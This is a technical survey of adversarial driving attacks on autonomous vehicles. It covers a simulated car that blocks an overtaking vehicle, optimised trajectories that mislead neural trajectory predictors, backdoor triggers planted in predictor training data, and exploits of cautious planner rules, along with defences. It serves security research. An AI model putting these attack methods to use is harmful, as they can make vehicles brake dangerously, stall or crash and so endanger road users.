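The equations for x and y update the vehicle's position in the direction it is pointing. The equation for ψ describes how the vehicle turns, which it does more quickly at higher speeds and sharper steering angles. L is the distance between the axles. The equation for v updates the speed according to the acceleration. At 20 metres per second, a vehicle moves 0.2 metres in each step.

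When the attack begins, B has just finished changing lanes, and a lane-keeping controller steers each vehicle straight ahead. From then on, the vehicles interact only by speeding up and slowing down, so x, v and a are the only variables that matter. The table gives the limits on each vehicle.

| | A (attacker) | B (target) |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 10 to 30 m/s | 10 to 30 m/s |
| Acceleration | −7 to +4 m/s² | −7 to +4 m/s² |
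| Jerk | −10 to +5 m/s³ | −11 to +6 m/s³ |
| Distance between axles | 2.9 m | 2.9 m |
| Steering angle | up to 30° either way | up to 30° either way |

Fossa and colleagues describe B as the more powerful vehicle, but it has the same top speed, acceleration and braking as A. Its only advantage is a higher limit on jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, which lets it switch between accelerating and braking slightly faster.

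### B's timetable and A's control law

B accelerates as hard as its limits allow for 4 seconds to get past A. If it has not succeeded by then, it brakes as hard as its limits allow for 4 seconds to return behind A. If that fails too, it accelerates again, and it keeps alternating until it is back in its lane. Each attempt has a time limit because staying in the oncoming lane is dangerous. Fossa and colleagues introduce the figure as "say, 4 seconds", so it is an illustration and doesn't come from a real vehicle.

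A sets its acceleration with this formula:

a_A(k) = â_B(k) + K_p (x_B(k) − x_A(k)) + K_v (v_B(k) − v_A(k))

The first term, â_B, is an estimate of B's current acceleration. If the vehicles were exactly level and moving at the same speed, a perfect estimate would be enough to keep them side by side.

The second term corrects the position. K_p is 0.25, so A adds 1 m/s² to its acceleration when B is 4 metres ahead, and subtracts the same amount when B is 4 metres behind.

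The third term corrects for the difference in speed. K_v is 0.5, so A adds 1 m/s² when B is 2 m/s faster. If B is accelerating at 3 m/s², is 2 metres ahead and is going 1 m/s faster, the formula gives 3 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 4 m/s², which is A's maximum acceleration.

Fossa and colleagues ran two versions of the attack, which differ only in the estimate â_B. In the copying version, the attacker knows nothing about B's timetable, and A uses the acceleration that B had one step earlier: â_B(k) = a_B(k − 1). In the anticipating version, the attacker knows the timetable or has a predictor that learned it from data. A sets â_B to zero during the last second before each of B's switches and copies B the rest of the time. A therefore eases off the accelerator early, and later eases off the brake early, but it doesn't start braking a second before B does.

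The third vehicle is due 20 seconds into the simulation, and B escapes if it gets more than 6 metres ahead of or behind A by then. The attack starts about 5 seconds in, so A has to keep B within that distance for roughly 15 seconds. B escaped from the copying attacker but not from the anticipating one.

### Why one second of warning is enough

When B switches from accelerating to braking, its acceleration must fall from +4 to −7 m/s², a change of 11. At their jerk limits, this change takes B 1.0 seconds (11/11) and A 1.1 seconds (11/10). Switching back takes B about 1.8 seconds (11/6) and A 2.2 seconds (11/5). Most of the copying attacker's delay must come from A's tighter jerk limits. Fossa and colleagues attribute the delay to the attacker's reliance on B's last observed acceleration, but that observation is only 0.01 seconds old.

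These delays are short, but each leaves a difference in speed that persists after both vehicles have finished switching. If A and B are level and travelling at the same speed just before a switch, B ends up about 0.5 m/s slower than A after switching to braking, and about 2 m/s faster after switching to accelerating. With a 2 m/s advantage, B gains 6 metres on A in three seconds.

A's correction terms are supposed to remove such differences, but A can't accelerate at more than 4 m/s² or brake at more than 7 m/s². It therefore can't catch up with a vehicle while that vehicle is accelerating at 4 m/s², and if it starts braking late, it can't stay beside a vehicle braking at 7 m/s².

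Anticipation solves this by reversing the error, so that A can correct it by braking or accelerating less hard than its limits allow. In the last second before B brakes, A's acceleration drops from 4 m/s² to about zero, so B gains roughly a metre and is the faster vehicle when it starts to brake. A can then draw level by braking less hard than B. In the last second before B accelerates again, A eases its braking from −7 to about −2 m/s². A is then the faster vehicle and can stay level by accelerating less hard than B.

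Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Safe-by-Construction Autonomous Vehicle Overtaking using Control Barrier Functions and Model Predictive Control*, found the same weakness while trying to prove an overtaking controller safe. At every moment, their controller plans both a way past the other car and a way back behind it, and they prove that at least one is always possible. The proof requires that the car in front only speeds up or only slows down during the manoeuvre. If that car exactly imitates the overtaker, the overtaker can neither pass nor merge back, so they write that "no safe control law exists".

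Their simulations show how much the alternation matters. When the car in front accelerated at 1 to 3 m/s², the overtaker got past in 29 of 30 runs. At 3 to 5 m/s² it succeeded in 11, and at 5 to 7 m/s² in none. Each time the overtaker gave up, it still kept a safe distance, because a car that only speeds up leaves space behind it. Yuan and colleagues set exact imitation aside because people usually consider it irrational or even illegal. That is reasonable for ordinary traffic, but an attacker could still do it.

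Exact imitation is impossible for a vehicle that has to see a movement before copying it. Anticipation brings A close enough.

### How much the simulation proves

The two versions differ only in one term of A's formula, so any difference in outcome comes from that term. The comparison shows that knowing when the target will switch can make up for slower controls. But Fossa and colleagues report only one set of parameters, so the simulation shows that the attack can work against this particular timetable, not how often it would work or which other planners it would work against.

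The timetable is the weakest part, because B alternates by the clock however often A blocks it by matching its moves. *Planning for Safe Abortable Overtaking Maneuvers in Autonomous Driving* (Palatti, Aksjonov and colleagues, 2021) describes a planner that re-evaluates its manoeuvre at every time step. Once it aborts, it stays slower than the other car until it has merged in behind. In the main test, behind a car travelling at 5 m/s, it pulled out at 9.9 seconds, aborted at 12.8, tried again at 23.7 and was back in its lane ahead of the other car at 30.6. An attacker could not predict those times from a clock. But the car in front was not trying to obstruct it, so the test doesn't show that this planner would escape from A.

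The way B ignores A is less artificial than it looks. In *A Game-Theoretic Predictive Control Framework with Statistical Collision Avoidance Constraints*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out that overtaking planners commonly assume that the other car's speed is known or constant. They also analysed recordings of more than 110,000 vehicles on German motorways and found that the overtaken drivers' acceleration varied most when the overtaking vehicle was about half a second ahead of them. The assumption is therefore least reliable just as the overtaker prepares to move in.

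The minimum speed of 10 m/s also helps the attacker. Four seconds of full braking, starting from an acceleration of 4 m/s², would reduce B's speed by 22.5 m/s. The gap between the highest and lowest permitted speeds is only 20 m/s, so B always reaches the minimum before a full braking phase ends. Once A reaches it too, they travel side by side at 36 km/h and B can't fall any further back. (The calculations above ignore the speed limits, so they explain the mechanism without reconstructing the exact run.)

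A also has perfect sensing. Its formula uses B's true position and speed at every step, along with B's true acceleration a hundredth of a second earlier. Yuan and colleagues added errors of up to 10% to the speed readings in their tests. At 20 m/s, a 10% error is 2 m/s, which would make A accelerate or brake unnecessarily by 1 m/s². Estimating acceleration is harder still. If A calculated it from two speed readings taken 0.01 seconds apart, an error of 0.1 m/s in one of them would throw the estimate off by 10 m/s². Averaging over a longer period would reduce this error but add delay.

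The anticipating attacker must also know when B's clock started and exactly how long each phase lasts. If A believes that B switches every 4 seconds when it really switches every 4.5, A will prepare for the second switch one second too early. A could limit the error to half a second by resetting its clock whenever it sees B switch, but irregular switching times would make even that difficult.

The 6-metre spacing is a simplification that favours B. It is measured between matching points on the two vehicles, so if each is 4.4 metres long, as in Yu and colleagues' simulations, only 1.6 metres separate their bumpers. Yu and colleagues require 6.08 metres plus the distance travelled in 1.5 seconds, or about 36 metres at 20 m/s. By that standard, B's escape from the copying attacker would still be dangerously tight, and A could keep B out of its lane more easily than the simulation suggests.

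Later work has tested a wider range of targets. *A Benchmark for Security Evaluation of Adversarial Manoeuvre Attacks in Autonomous Driving* (Emamy, Maugeri and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulator in which attackers can use only physically valid driving and have no access to the target's software. In highway tests, an attacker trained by trial and error (reinforcement learning) raised the target's rate of failed missions by 10 percentage points. This supports the claim that driving alone can be an attack, but a failed mission is not necessarily a crash. The results are also preliminary and provide little evidence about overtaking.

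### What would free the overtaking vehicle

Fossa and colleagues did not test any changes to B, so the estimates below come from analysis based on their published limits rather than from their simulation.

Braking for longer does little to get B behind A. Suppose B starts level with A at 30 m/s and brakes as hard as it can, and A, which has no warning, copies it. By the time both have slowed to 10 m/s, B is only about two metres behind. Without the minimum speed, B could brake to a standstill, but it would still end up less than three metres behind. The gap stays small because A has almost the same brakes and applies them only a fraction of a second later.

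Braking harder works better if A can't brake as hard. If B could brake at 9 m/s² and A only at 7 m/s², full braking would open a 6-metre gap in about 2.5 seconds. B would have to start at high speed and be free to slow below 10 m/s. An attacker could prevent B from opening this gap by choosing a vehicle with good brakes.

A higher top speed helps the overtaking vehicle. Yu and colleagues simulated an overtaker whose planner predicts how the other driver will respond, and it passed a driver who accelerated to stay ahead. But they used a one-way road and gave the overtaker a higher speed limit, 19.67 m/s against 17.88 m/s. With that advantage of 1.79 m/s, the overtaker would open a gap of 6 metres in about three and a half seconds. It would take more than 18 seconds to reach the study's own safe distance of about 33 metres, which is too long if an oncoming vehicle is 15 seconds away.

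B could also stop in the wrong lane. Stopping from 30 m/s takes about five seconds, which leaves roughly ten before the third vehicle arrives. A could stop beside B and block the road, but the oncoming driver would be braking for a stationary obstacle instead of a car approaching at speed. The attacker would therefore probably cause an obstruction instead of a head-on crash, provided the oncoming driver can see far enough ahead.

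A planner could also replace the fixed 4 seconds with a calculated limit. *Bringing Network Coding into Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) defines an "abort deadline", the latest moment at which the overtaking vehicle can brake hard, steer back in behind the other vehicle and still avoid a collision. The deadline is only as reliable as the forecast of the other vehicle's speed, and an attacker who slows down whenever B does would make the deadline earlier without warning.

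The surest defence is for B not to pull out. If B and the third vehicle each travel at 25 m/s, they approach each other at 50 m/s, so they are 750 metres apart 15 seconds before they meet. Bauske and Fleig (2025), in *You Shall Not Pass*, put the range of current in-car sensors at about 250 metres, while safe overtaking can require 900 metres. At 50 m/s, a range of 250 metres gives B five seconds of warning. Bauske and Fleig knew of no commercial system that helped drivers to overtake on roads with oncoming traffic. A future vehicle that shares sensor data with others might overtake more often, which would expose it to this attack.

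Some planners do overtake, but keep revising the manoeuvre. The planner in *Unifying Decision Making and Trajectory Planning in Automated Driving* (2026) chooses both the timing and the path, and updates its plan as the other vehicles' future positions become less uncertain. In a simulation with a slow car ahead and two oncoming vehicles, the automated vehicle had passed the slow car and returned to its lane by 55 seconds. How well such a planner would handle A depends on which movements of the car ahead it allows for. If it allows only for a moderate increase in speed, A could still trap the vehicle. If it allows for a car that matches every change of speed, Yuan and colleagues' argument implies that the vehicle will never start to overtake on a two-way road, because no such manoeuvre is safe enough.

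## Manoeuvres that mislead a vehicle's predictions

Unlike the target in the overtaking simulation, some vehicles forecast their neighbours' movements. This exposes them to a different attack, in which a neighbour drives in a way that makes the forecast wrong. For example, a car in the next lane might weave by a few tens of centimetres without leaving its lane, and the target might then forecast a lane change and brake.

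### From a few positions to a forecast

The predictor is usually a neural network. In experiments with nuScenes, a collection of recorded city driving, it typically receives a road user's last four positions, half a second apart, and returns twelve predicted positions covering the next six seconds. Some networks also use a map, each vehicle's heading or the movements of nearby vehicles. Engineers train the network on recorded drives, adjusting it until its forecasts are close to where the vehicles went.

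Small changes in the input matter because the forecast covers much more time than the observation. Suppose a car's last four sideways positions, measured half a second apart, are 0, 0, 0 and 0.2 metres. A predictor that simply continued the last step, at 0.4 metres per second, would place the car 2.6 metres to the side after six seconds, well into the next lane.

Trained networks extrapolate less crudely, but their training data contains little except smooth driving. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2022) found in *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* that misleading trajectories change acceleration frequently, which normal ones rarely do. Networks therefore have few examples from which to learn what a car driving this way will do next.

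A predictor that is accurate in normal traffic can still be vulnerable to attack. Of the three predictors in the study, Trajectron++ was the most accurate on ordinary drives, but under attack a simpler network called FQA had smaller errors than Trajectron++ on two of the three datasets. FQA relies mainly on a vehicle's last two positions, so an attacker gains little by altering the earlier ones.

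### The attack as an optimisation problem

Write X for the positions that the target would normally observe, δ for small shifts to those positions, f for the predictor, and Y for the positions that the attacker's car goes on to occupy. The attacker looks for the shifts that

maximise E(f(X + δ), Y)

while no position moves by more than a set distance, and speed, acceleration and jerk stay within limits. The distance limit keeps the driving normal-looking, and the others keep it physically possible.

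E measures the error of the forecast. The usual choice is the average displacement error, or ADE:

ADE = (1/T) Σ ‖p_t − y_t‖

Here p_t is the forecast position at step t, y_t is the actual position, and T is the number of steps. If a car drives straight on but the forecast puts it 0.5, 1.5 and 4 metres too far left after one, two and three seconds, the ADE is (0.5 + 1.5 + 4)/3 = 2 metres. The final displacement error, which counts only the last position, is 4 metres.

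A forecast that put the car 0.5, 1.5 and 4 metres too far ahead in its own lane would have the same ADE but give a vehicle alongside little reason to brake. Zhang and colleagues therefore also maximised the error in one chosen direction, such as sideways to fake a lane change or backwards to fake braking. *EL-Attack*, by Bai, Tian and colleagues, aims more directly at the target's reaction. It chooses a point in the lane ahead of the target and favours trajectories whose forecast passes close to that point, so that the target predicts the attacker will move into its path.

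To find the shifts, a computer can start from random ones and calculate how a slight change to each would affect the error. It then adjusts them all to increase the error, scales them back if they break a limit, and repeats. This method requires access to the predictor's internal parameters. *DTP-Attack* needs only to learn from each query whether the error exceeds a threshold. It starts with a large distortion that already misleads the predictor and shrinks it step by step, checking each time that the error is still above the threshold.

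### How large the errors become

Zhang and colleagues used 100 scenes each from nuScenes and Apolloscape, which cover city driving, and NGSIM, which covers motorways. They allowed each position to shift by at most a metre, because a car 1.7 metres wide in the middle of a 3.7-metre lane has a metre to spare on each side. They also required speed, acceleration and jerk to stay within three standard deviations of the dataset's average.

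The attacks raised average displacement error (ADE) by 167% on average and final displacement error by 150%. In 62.2% of attacks, the forecast's average deviation exceeded 1.85 metres, half a lane's width. The effect varied widely. The ADE of Trajectron++ on Apolloscape rose from 1.31 to 7.11 metres. That of another predictor, GRIP++, on the motorway data rose only from 7.29 to 9.24 metres, because its error was already high before the attack.

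These figures describe one forecast at one moment, but a vehicle makes a new forecast several times a second. When Zhang and colleagues optimised a trajectory to mislead every forecast for three seconds, the average sideways error on Apolloscape fell from 2.49 metres to 0.95 metres, and the share of deviations above half a lane's width fell from 53.6% to 22%. Misleading every forecast is harder because each position appears in several overlapping histories, so a shift that increases the error in one forecast may reduce it in the next.

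Tightening the distance limit weakened the attack, but the single-forecast version still raised ADE on Apolloscape by 86% with shifts of at most 20 centimetres.

*DTP-Attack* tested the effect of giving the predictor a map, which an attacker can't alter by moving. The attack on Trajectron++ succeeded in 78% of nuScenes scenes without a map and 41% with one. An attack counted as successful if the average forecast error exceeded 2 metres sideways or 3 metres along the lane, and the path was drivable according to a vehicle model. Across all the predictors and datasets, the success rate ranged from 41% to 81%.

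### Whether a car could drive the path

Limits taken from a dataset are only as accurate as its measurements. Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2022) point out in *AdvDO* that the highest acceleration in nuScenes is over 20 m/s², about twice what a top sports car can manage. The dataset's positions are recorded half a second apart, which is too sparse to give reliable accelerations.

Zhang and colleagues' search almost stopped working when Cao and colleagues gave it realistic limits. Against AgentFormer, a predictor that uses a map, the search raised ADE from 1.83 metres to only 1.88, compared with 2.34 under the original limits. Cao and colleagues' own method raised it to 3.39 metres within the realistic limits. Their method alters the car's acceleration and the curvature of its path, then calculates the positions with a bicycle model like the one in the overtaking simulation, so a car could follow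 every path it considers.

*SA-Attack* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2024) makes the path drivable by simulating a driver. It first searches for a misleading path, ignoring vehicle dynamics, and then has a simulated car follow that path by steering towards a point further along it. That point is further away at higher speeds, so the method adapts to slow and fast traffic. The car also rejoins its original route smoothly. The attack raised average displacement error by 120% and final displacement error by 82%. None of its trajectories needed an acceleration above 1.8 m/s², whereas about a tenth of those from Zhang and colleagues' method needed more than 6 m/s².

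*Safe Driving Adversarial Trajectory Can Mislead* (2024) describes an attack designed to look even more like human driving. It succeeded more than 87% of the time against two predictors on two datasets, and in a production-grade simulator its trajectories made automated vehicles brake hard. Its success rate can't be compared with those of *DTP-Attack* without a common definition of success.

Most of this work has a subtler flaw. Researchers usually alter the attacker's past positions and then compare the forecast with the path the car took in the original recording, which the altered car may no longer be able to follow. For example, a driver who plans to turn left might disguise the approach so well that the turn becomes physically impossible. The target would correctly forecast that the car will go straight on, but researchers would count this as a large error because the car turned left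 in the recording.

Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues (2025) avoid this by altering the past and the future together. They used 1,024 left turns that 16 people made across the path of an oncoming automated vehicle in a driving simulator. Trajectron++ used 1.2 seconds of each turn to predict the next 1.2 seconds. The table gives the results of attacks designed to maximise ADE.

| How the researchers altered the turning car's path | ADE | Average acceleration |
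|---|---|---|
| No alteration | 0.115 m | 0.5 m/s² |
| Moving its positions directly | 4.045 m | 53.4 m/s² |
| Moving its positions within Zhang and colleagues' limits | 3.073 m | 49.4 m/s² |
| Changing acceleration and steering, with no check on the future | 1.030 m | 1.7 m/s² |
| Changing acceleration and steering, with the future close to the original turn | 0.250 m | 0.9 m/s² |

The two largest errors come from paths that no car could drive. Their average acceleration is about five times that of gravity, and their curves are tighter than the rim of a dinner plate. The most realistic attack doubles the error, but the increase is only 13.5 centimetres.

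The comparison is somewhat unfair to Zhang and colleagues, because their method takes its limits from the dataset, and the crashes in the simulator data widened those limits. A forecast of 1.2 seconds also leaves little time for an error to grow. Even so, the table is a good reason to distrust any forecast error reported without the accelerations needed to produce it.

Schumann and colleagues also tried to hide a real collision instead of faking one. Over 70% of the resulting trajectories were on a collision course that the forecasts missed, with at most 1.2 seconds left. The oncoming vehicle in the data always kept a constant speed, so the 70% figure includes crashes that late braking might have softened or prevented.

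Unlike the other attacks, this one barely changed the motion that the predictor observed. When the researchers altered acceleration and steering, the observed part of the path moved by only 5 to 7 centimetres at most, on average. It still looked like an ordinary left turn, and the predictor forecast one. The danger came from what the attacker did afterwards, which past motion could hardly reveal. A better predictor would therefore be of little use, and the planner would have to allow for hostile movements even when the forecast looks safe.

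### A trigger planted in training

An attacker with access to the training data could plant a backdoor, which is a hidden response that a network learns during training. For example, the attacker could add recordings in which one car taps its brakes twice and the car in front then turns sharply. The network would learn this connection and still forecast ordinary traffic well, but when an accomplice taps the brakes twice, it would wrongly forecast that the car in front will turn sharply.

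Messaoud and colleagues (2024) studied predictors of this kind, in which another vehicle's movement triggers the hidden response. The attacking driver can perform a simple manoeuvre from memory and does not have to compute a path, which is otherwise the hardest part of an attack on the road. The difficult part is now corrupting the manufacturer's data, which someone must do beforehand. That is tampering, so only the last step resembles an interaction attack.

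### From a wrong forecast to a dangerous plan

A wrong forecast can cause harm only if the planner acts on it. In one case from Zhang and colleagues, a car drives alongside the target and shifts its path by no more than half a metre over three seconds. The average leftward error in the target's forecast of the car's path rises from 0.18 to 1.27 metres, and the forecast path now crosses the target's own. Under the planning rules of Baidu Apollo, an open-source driving system, the target would try to brake at 12 m/s². Few cars can brake that hard, and a driver close behind would have very little time to react.

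In another case, the attacker does change lane, but the forecasts keep showing it going straight, so the target detects the manoeuvre 2.5 seconds late. Zhang and colleagues also reproduced a fake lane change against Apollo 6.0 in a driving simulator, and the car braked.

Cao and colleagues measured how often wrong forecasts led to accidents, using 150 recorded scenes and two planners. One planner follows rules that keep the vehicle in the middle of its lane, and the other optimises the vehicle's path over the next few seconds. When the vehicle followed a single six-second plan to the end, it collided in 26 scenes with the rule-based planner and in 10 with the optimising planner. When it replanned every half second, as real vehicles do, collisions fell to 12 and 7. With the optimising planner, the vehicle also left the road in 43 scenes without replanning and in 23 with it. The rule-based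 planner never took the vehicle off the road, but it also could not swerve to avoid a collision.

Replanning therefore removes much of the danger and leaves a collision rate of 5% to 8%. I would treat that as the rate for an unusually well-informed attacker, since Cao and colleagues gave theirs the predictor's parameters and everyone's future movements. The other cars also followed their recorded paths whatever the target did, whereas a real driver behind a braking car would try to stop.

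Bai and colleagues came closest to a road test. They ran a real test car with Autoware, another open-source driving system, and fed it simulated attack vehicles. On a straight road, the predicted path resembled a U-turn and the car made an emergency stop. On a bend, the car broke a traffic rule and came to a standstill. These are single demonstrations, but they show that a wrong prediction can cause a complete driving system to brake a physical car.

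Nobody had to drive the attacking car in that test, and doing so would be difficult because the attacker must forecast the surrounding traffic, compute a path and follow it precisely. When Zhang and colleagues replaced perfect knowledge of other vehicles' movements with forecasts in 75 scenes, the attack kept 95% of its effect. Following the path is harder than forecasting the traffic. At 15 metres per second, a driver who is a tenth of a second late is 1.5 metres behind the computed position, which is more than the largest shift the attack allows.

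Software could follow the path more closely than a person could, and *Safe Driving Adversarial Trajectory Can Mislead* found that its attack tolerated noise in the target's measurements. In *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving*, however, Lou, Zhu and colleagues judge that attacks through the attacker's own trajectory have "limited real-world applicability", and they attack the target's sensors instead.

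A human driver can try to make the target brake more crudely, without a computer, by steering towards the lane line and then back. The optimised manoeuvre is less conspicuous. When Cao and colleagues showed their trajectories to people, the viewers thought that only 4.4% broke the rules of the road.

### Defences and what they cost

Misleading trajectories tend to be jerky, so one defence is to smooth them. Zhang and colleagues replaced each position with the average of itself and its two neighbours, which shrinks a lone sideways shift of 30 centimetres to 10. They also added random shifts to half of the training trajectories. Together, the two measures reduced the error under attack by 26%, even when the attacker knew about the defence, but increased the error in normal traffic by 11%. With the car alongside, the target braked at 6 m/s² instead of 12. The defence failed against the hidden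 lane change because that trajectory was already smooth.

Smoothing only suspicious trajectories should add less error in normal traffic than smoothing all of them. Zhang and colleagues' best detector flags a trajectory when its acceleration varies too much. It caught 88% of the attacks but also flagged 27% of normal trajectories. If one car in 10,000 were attacking, the detector would also flag about 2,700 normal drivers. A vehicle could hardly treat them all as hostile, but it could tolerate the error from smoothing their trajectories. With this detector, smoothing reduced the error under attack by 12% and raised it in normal traffic by 6%. Attacks with gentle accelerations, like Yin and colleagues', would probably be harder to detect.

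Adversarial training goes further than random shifts. Engineers compute attacks against the network as it learns and train it to forecast correctly despite them. Zhang and colleagues decided against it because it takes a lot of computation and because a network trained against attacks with one goal, such as fake lane changes, may remain vulnerable to attacks with other goals.

Later results are more encouraging. In *Robust Trajectory Prediction against Adversarial Attacks* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2022), adversarial training with extra training data improved performance under attack by 46% and worsened it in normal traffic by 3%. When connected to a planner, the predictor trained this way also led to significantly fewer collisions and departures from the road. *AdvDO* found that training on attacks that a vehicle could actually drive improved robustness by 54%, while training on the less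 realistic search attack did much worse.

A defence from March 2026 can work without retraining. Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction*, add random noise to the observed trajectory, make a forecast, repeat this 20 times and average the results:

g(x) = (1/N) Σ f(x + ε_i), with N = 20

An attack that depends on a precise pattern of shifts should work on few of the noisy copies, so the average should move less. The table gives ADE for two predictors under shifts of up to 25 centimetres, using the noise setting that helped each one most consistently.

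| Predictor and setting | Normal traffic, without → with defence | Under attack, without → with defence |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++, left turns | 0.473 → 0.471 m | 0.663 → 0.637 m |
| Trajectron++, roundabouts | 0.116 → 0.341 m | 4.989 → 1.405 m |
| ADAPT, left turns | 1.169 → 1.164 m | 1.867 → 1.509 m |
| ADAPT, roundabouts | 0.537 → 0.494 m | 0.655 → 0.541 m |

The defence reduces the error under attack in every row, but by less than three centimetres in the first. On roundabouts the reduction is large, but the error in normal traffic triples. A third of a metre may be acceptable to avoid errors of five metres. Retraining Trajectron++ with noise in its acceleration and steering gave a better trade-off on roundabouts, with an error of 0.487 metres under attack and 0.376 metres in normal traffic.

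Poorly chosen noise can make predictions worse. With the strongest noise in acceleration and steering and no retraining, the error of Trajectron++ on roundabouts under the same attack rose to 10.6 metres, twice its error with no defence. An engineer would have to tune the noise for each predictor and each kind of road, and the vehicle would have to compute 20 forecasts instead of one. Averaging is also unlikely to help much against a simple feint, because a car that drifts steadily towards the line still drifts in all 20 noisy copies.

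## Manoeuvres that exploit rules for braking, yielding and following

An attacker can manipulate a car even when all its forecasts are correct. Suppose a planner never changes lanes while another vehicle is close to the space the car would enter. An attacker can keep the car from reaching its exit by staying close to that space. The car measures the attacker's position accurately, correctly forecasts that he will stay there, and follows its rule. Smoothing his trajectory or retraining the predictor would not help, because the measurement and the forecast are already correct.

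These attacks usually make the vehicle stop needlessly or abandon a manoeuvre. There is much weaker evidence that planning rules cause collisions.

### Stops that nothing on the road justifies

*Too Afraid to Drive* (Wan, Shen and colleagues, 2022) reports the first systematic search for needless stops. The attacker can only add ordinary things to the scene, such as cardboard boxes, parked bicycles, pedestrians on the pavement or cars that obey the traffic rules. Stopping for a box in the car's lane is correct, so the search needed a definition of an excessive stop.

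That definition is the "planning invariant". It names a driving situation, sets conditions on everything nearby, and states what the car should keep doing while those conditions hold. For a car following its lane, the invariant is roughly:

if every nearby object meets the condition for its type, the car must not stop

Static objects must lie entirely outside the car's lane. Other vehicles must be following the car or showing no sign of entering its lane, and pedestrians must be off the road and not heading towards it. The definition is deliberately narrow. A car may slow down to pass a box at the kerb but breaks the rule if it stops for the box.

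The search tool, PlanFuzz, adds objects to simulated drives and changes them at random. If an object breaks a condition, the tool moves it to the nearest permitted place. It then scores each attempt by how close it came to making the planner stop the car. For example, if the planner calculates that 2.3 metres of the lane are free and the car is 2.11 metres wide, the attempt fell 19 centimetres short of causing a stop. The tool keeps changes that shrink this margin. PlanFuzz took 46 seconds on average to find a flaw, while a general-purpose testing tool found none of the same flaws in 24 hours.

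Wan and colleagues tested two versions of Baidu's Apollo (3.0 and 5.0) and one of Autoware, and found nine flaws. Eight could keep the car from reaching its destination, seven by stopping it permanently, and the ninth caused an emergency stop. The simplest involves two boxes, one on either side of a narrow road. Apollo 5.0 kept 0.4 metres clear of every static object, so boxes just outside a 2.7-metre lane left 1.9 metres, less than the width of the car, and the planner classed the empty lane as blocked. Autoware kept 1.2 metres clear, and in simulation it stopped about 10 metres before the boxes and was still there half an hour later.

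Three of the nine flaws involve the attacker's own movement, which makes exploiting them an interaction attack, unlike placing boxes. The most striking needs only a car that follows the target. Before changing lanes, Apollo checked whether any nearby vehicle was within 2.5 metres of the centre of the lane it was about to enter. If the lanes are 3.5 metres wide and a follower 2.11 metres wide is in the middle of the target's own lane, the follower's nearer side is 3.5 − 1.055 = 2.445 metres from the centre of the next lane, so Apollo would have counted it as being in the way. If the lanes are 3.6 metres wide, the follower has to drift about 5 centimetres towards that lane, which still leaves it some 70 centimetres from the lane line.

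In the simulation, the target gave up its lane change even though the next lane was empty, and missed its best route. An attacker within about 8 metres could follow it onto each new route and repeat the manoeuvre. The attacker doesn't need to compute a trajectory or time the manoeuvre precisely, and looks like an ordinary tailgater to other drivers.

The other two flaws are harder to exploit. A pedestrian leaving a crossing could make Apollo brake hard even though its path was clear, and could prolong the braking by controlling how they walked. To make Autoware brake, an attacker needed two cars driving ahead of it in other lanes.

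Only one of the nine flaws looked like a programming mistake. Wan and colleagues attribute the rest to cautious settings and cautious judgements about what others intend. These are harder to fix because a smaller safety margin might cause crashes. The researchers suggest a margin that shrinks as the car slows. This would help with the boxes, since a car can pass them slowly. It wouldn't help with the tailgater, but a better check could have shown that the tailgater was behind the car.

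These findings all concern open-source software from several years ago, and the researchers had its source code. In their only physical test, they manually drove a car past the boxes and fed the recorded sensor data to Autoware, which output a stop decision in every frame. The results show that excessive caution can be specific enough to exploit, but not how often the same attacks would work on a commercial robotaxi.

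### Later tests for standstill

*SafePlanner* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested the later Apollo 7.0 with a simpler criterion. Besides collisions and failed missions, the tool records "immobility" when the car stays still for longer than a set time without a reason such as a stop sign. This criterion catches long standstills without anyone having to specify what the surrounding objects may do, but it can't tell an excessive stop from a sensible long one.

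The tool combined changes of driving situation, such as moving from an ordinary lane to a junction, with the behaviour of one other vehicle. It found 520 hazardous behaviours in 20,635 test cases, and Kim and colleagues traced them to 15 causes. Because the search favoured dangerous situations, the 2.5% rate does not measure how often Apollo fails in traffic.

Apollo forbids all lane changes near junctions, so it waits if a vehicle stops in front of it there. According to its documentation, it should find a new route after a long wait, but Kim and colleagues found that the software had no way out of this situation. An attacker could therefore block the car near a junction for as long as they stayed parked in front of it.

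Other standstills had little to do with the neighbouring vehicle. In one, the car failed to change lanes before a stop sign and calculated a new route, which erased its planning history. Its nose had already crossed the stop line, so the software treated the situation as ordinary driving. But Apollo stops at signs by placing a virtual wall in front of the car, and only the stop-sign routine can remove it, so the car stayed there permanently. In another case, two lane centres were 3.88 metres apart and the software accepted at most 3.8, so the car never moved over for its turn.

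An attacker might still exploit the stop-sign fault by causing the failed lane change that precedes it, but would have to block the lane change at just the right distance from the sign. Kim and colleagues did not present this as an attack. They wrote patches for four of the 15 causes, including this one, and the problems disappeared without apparent side effects. Some standstills can therefore be fixed without reducing safety, which is more hopeful than the trade-off that Wan and colleagues described.

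Excessive caution persists in newer versions of Autoware. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Autoware.Universe in a simulation of Mcity, the University of Michigan's test track. When another vehicle cut in, the software never collided with it, but overreacted in 81% of cases. It failed 8 of the 14 tests, and collided in 71% of cases when an oncoming vehicle strayed into its lane and in 79% when a pedestrian crossed away from a crosswalk. The same software can be too cautious in one situation and dangerous in another, so designers can't treat caution as a single setting.

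### Manoeuvres that end in a collision

*Discovering Adversarial Driving Maneuvers against Autonomous Vehicles* (Song, Ozmen and colleagues, 2023) presents Acero, a tool that searches for ways to make a target crash while the attacker stays unharmed and appears innocent. Acero forbids the attacking car to ignore signals, drive on the wrong side, hit anyone or follow another vehicle too closely. It also limits throttle, brake and steering to 60% of their maximum, which rules out slamming on the brakes in front of the target.

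Acero measures how close the target is to breaking a safety requirement. For collisions, it divides the distance to an obstacle by the speed at which the target is approaching, then subtracts the time the target needs to respond. A target 24 metres from a stopped car and approaching at 8 metres per second would reach it in three seconds. If the target needs two seconds to respond, its margin is one second. Acero simulates several possible commands for the attacking car, rewinding the simulation after each one, and keeps the command that reduces the margin most. It repeats this until the margin reaches zero or Acero reaches its limit on commands.

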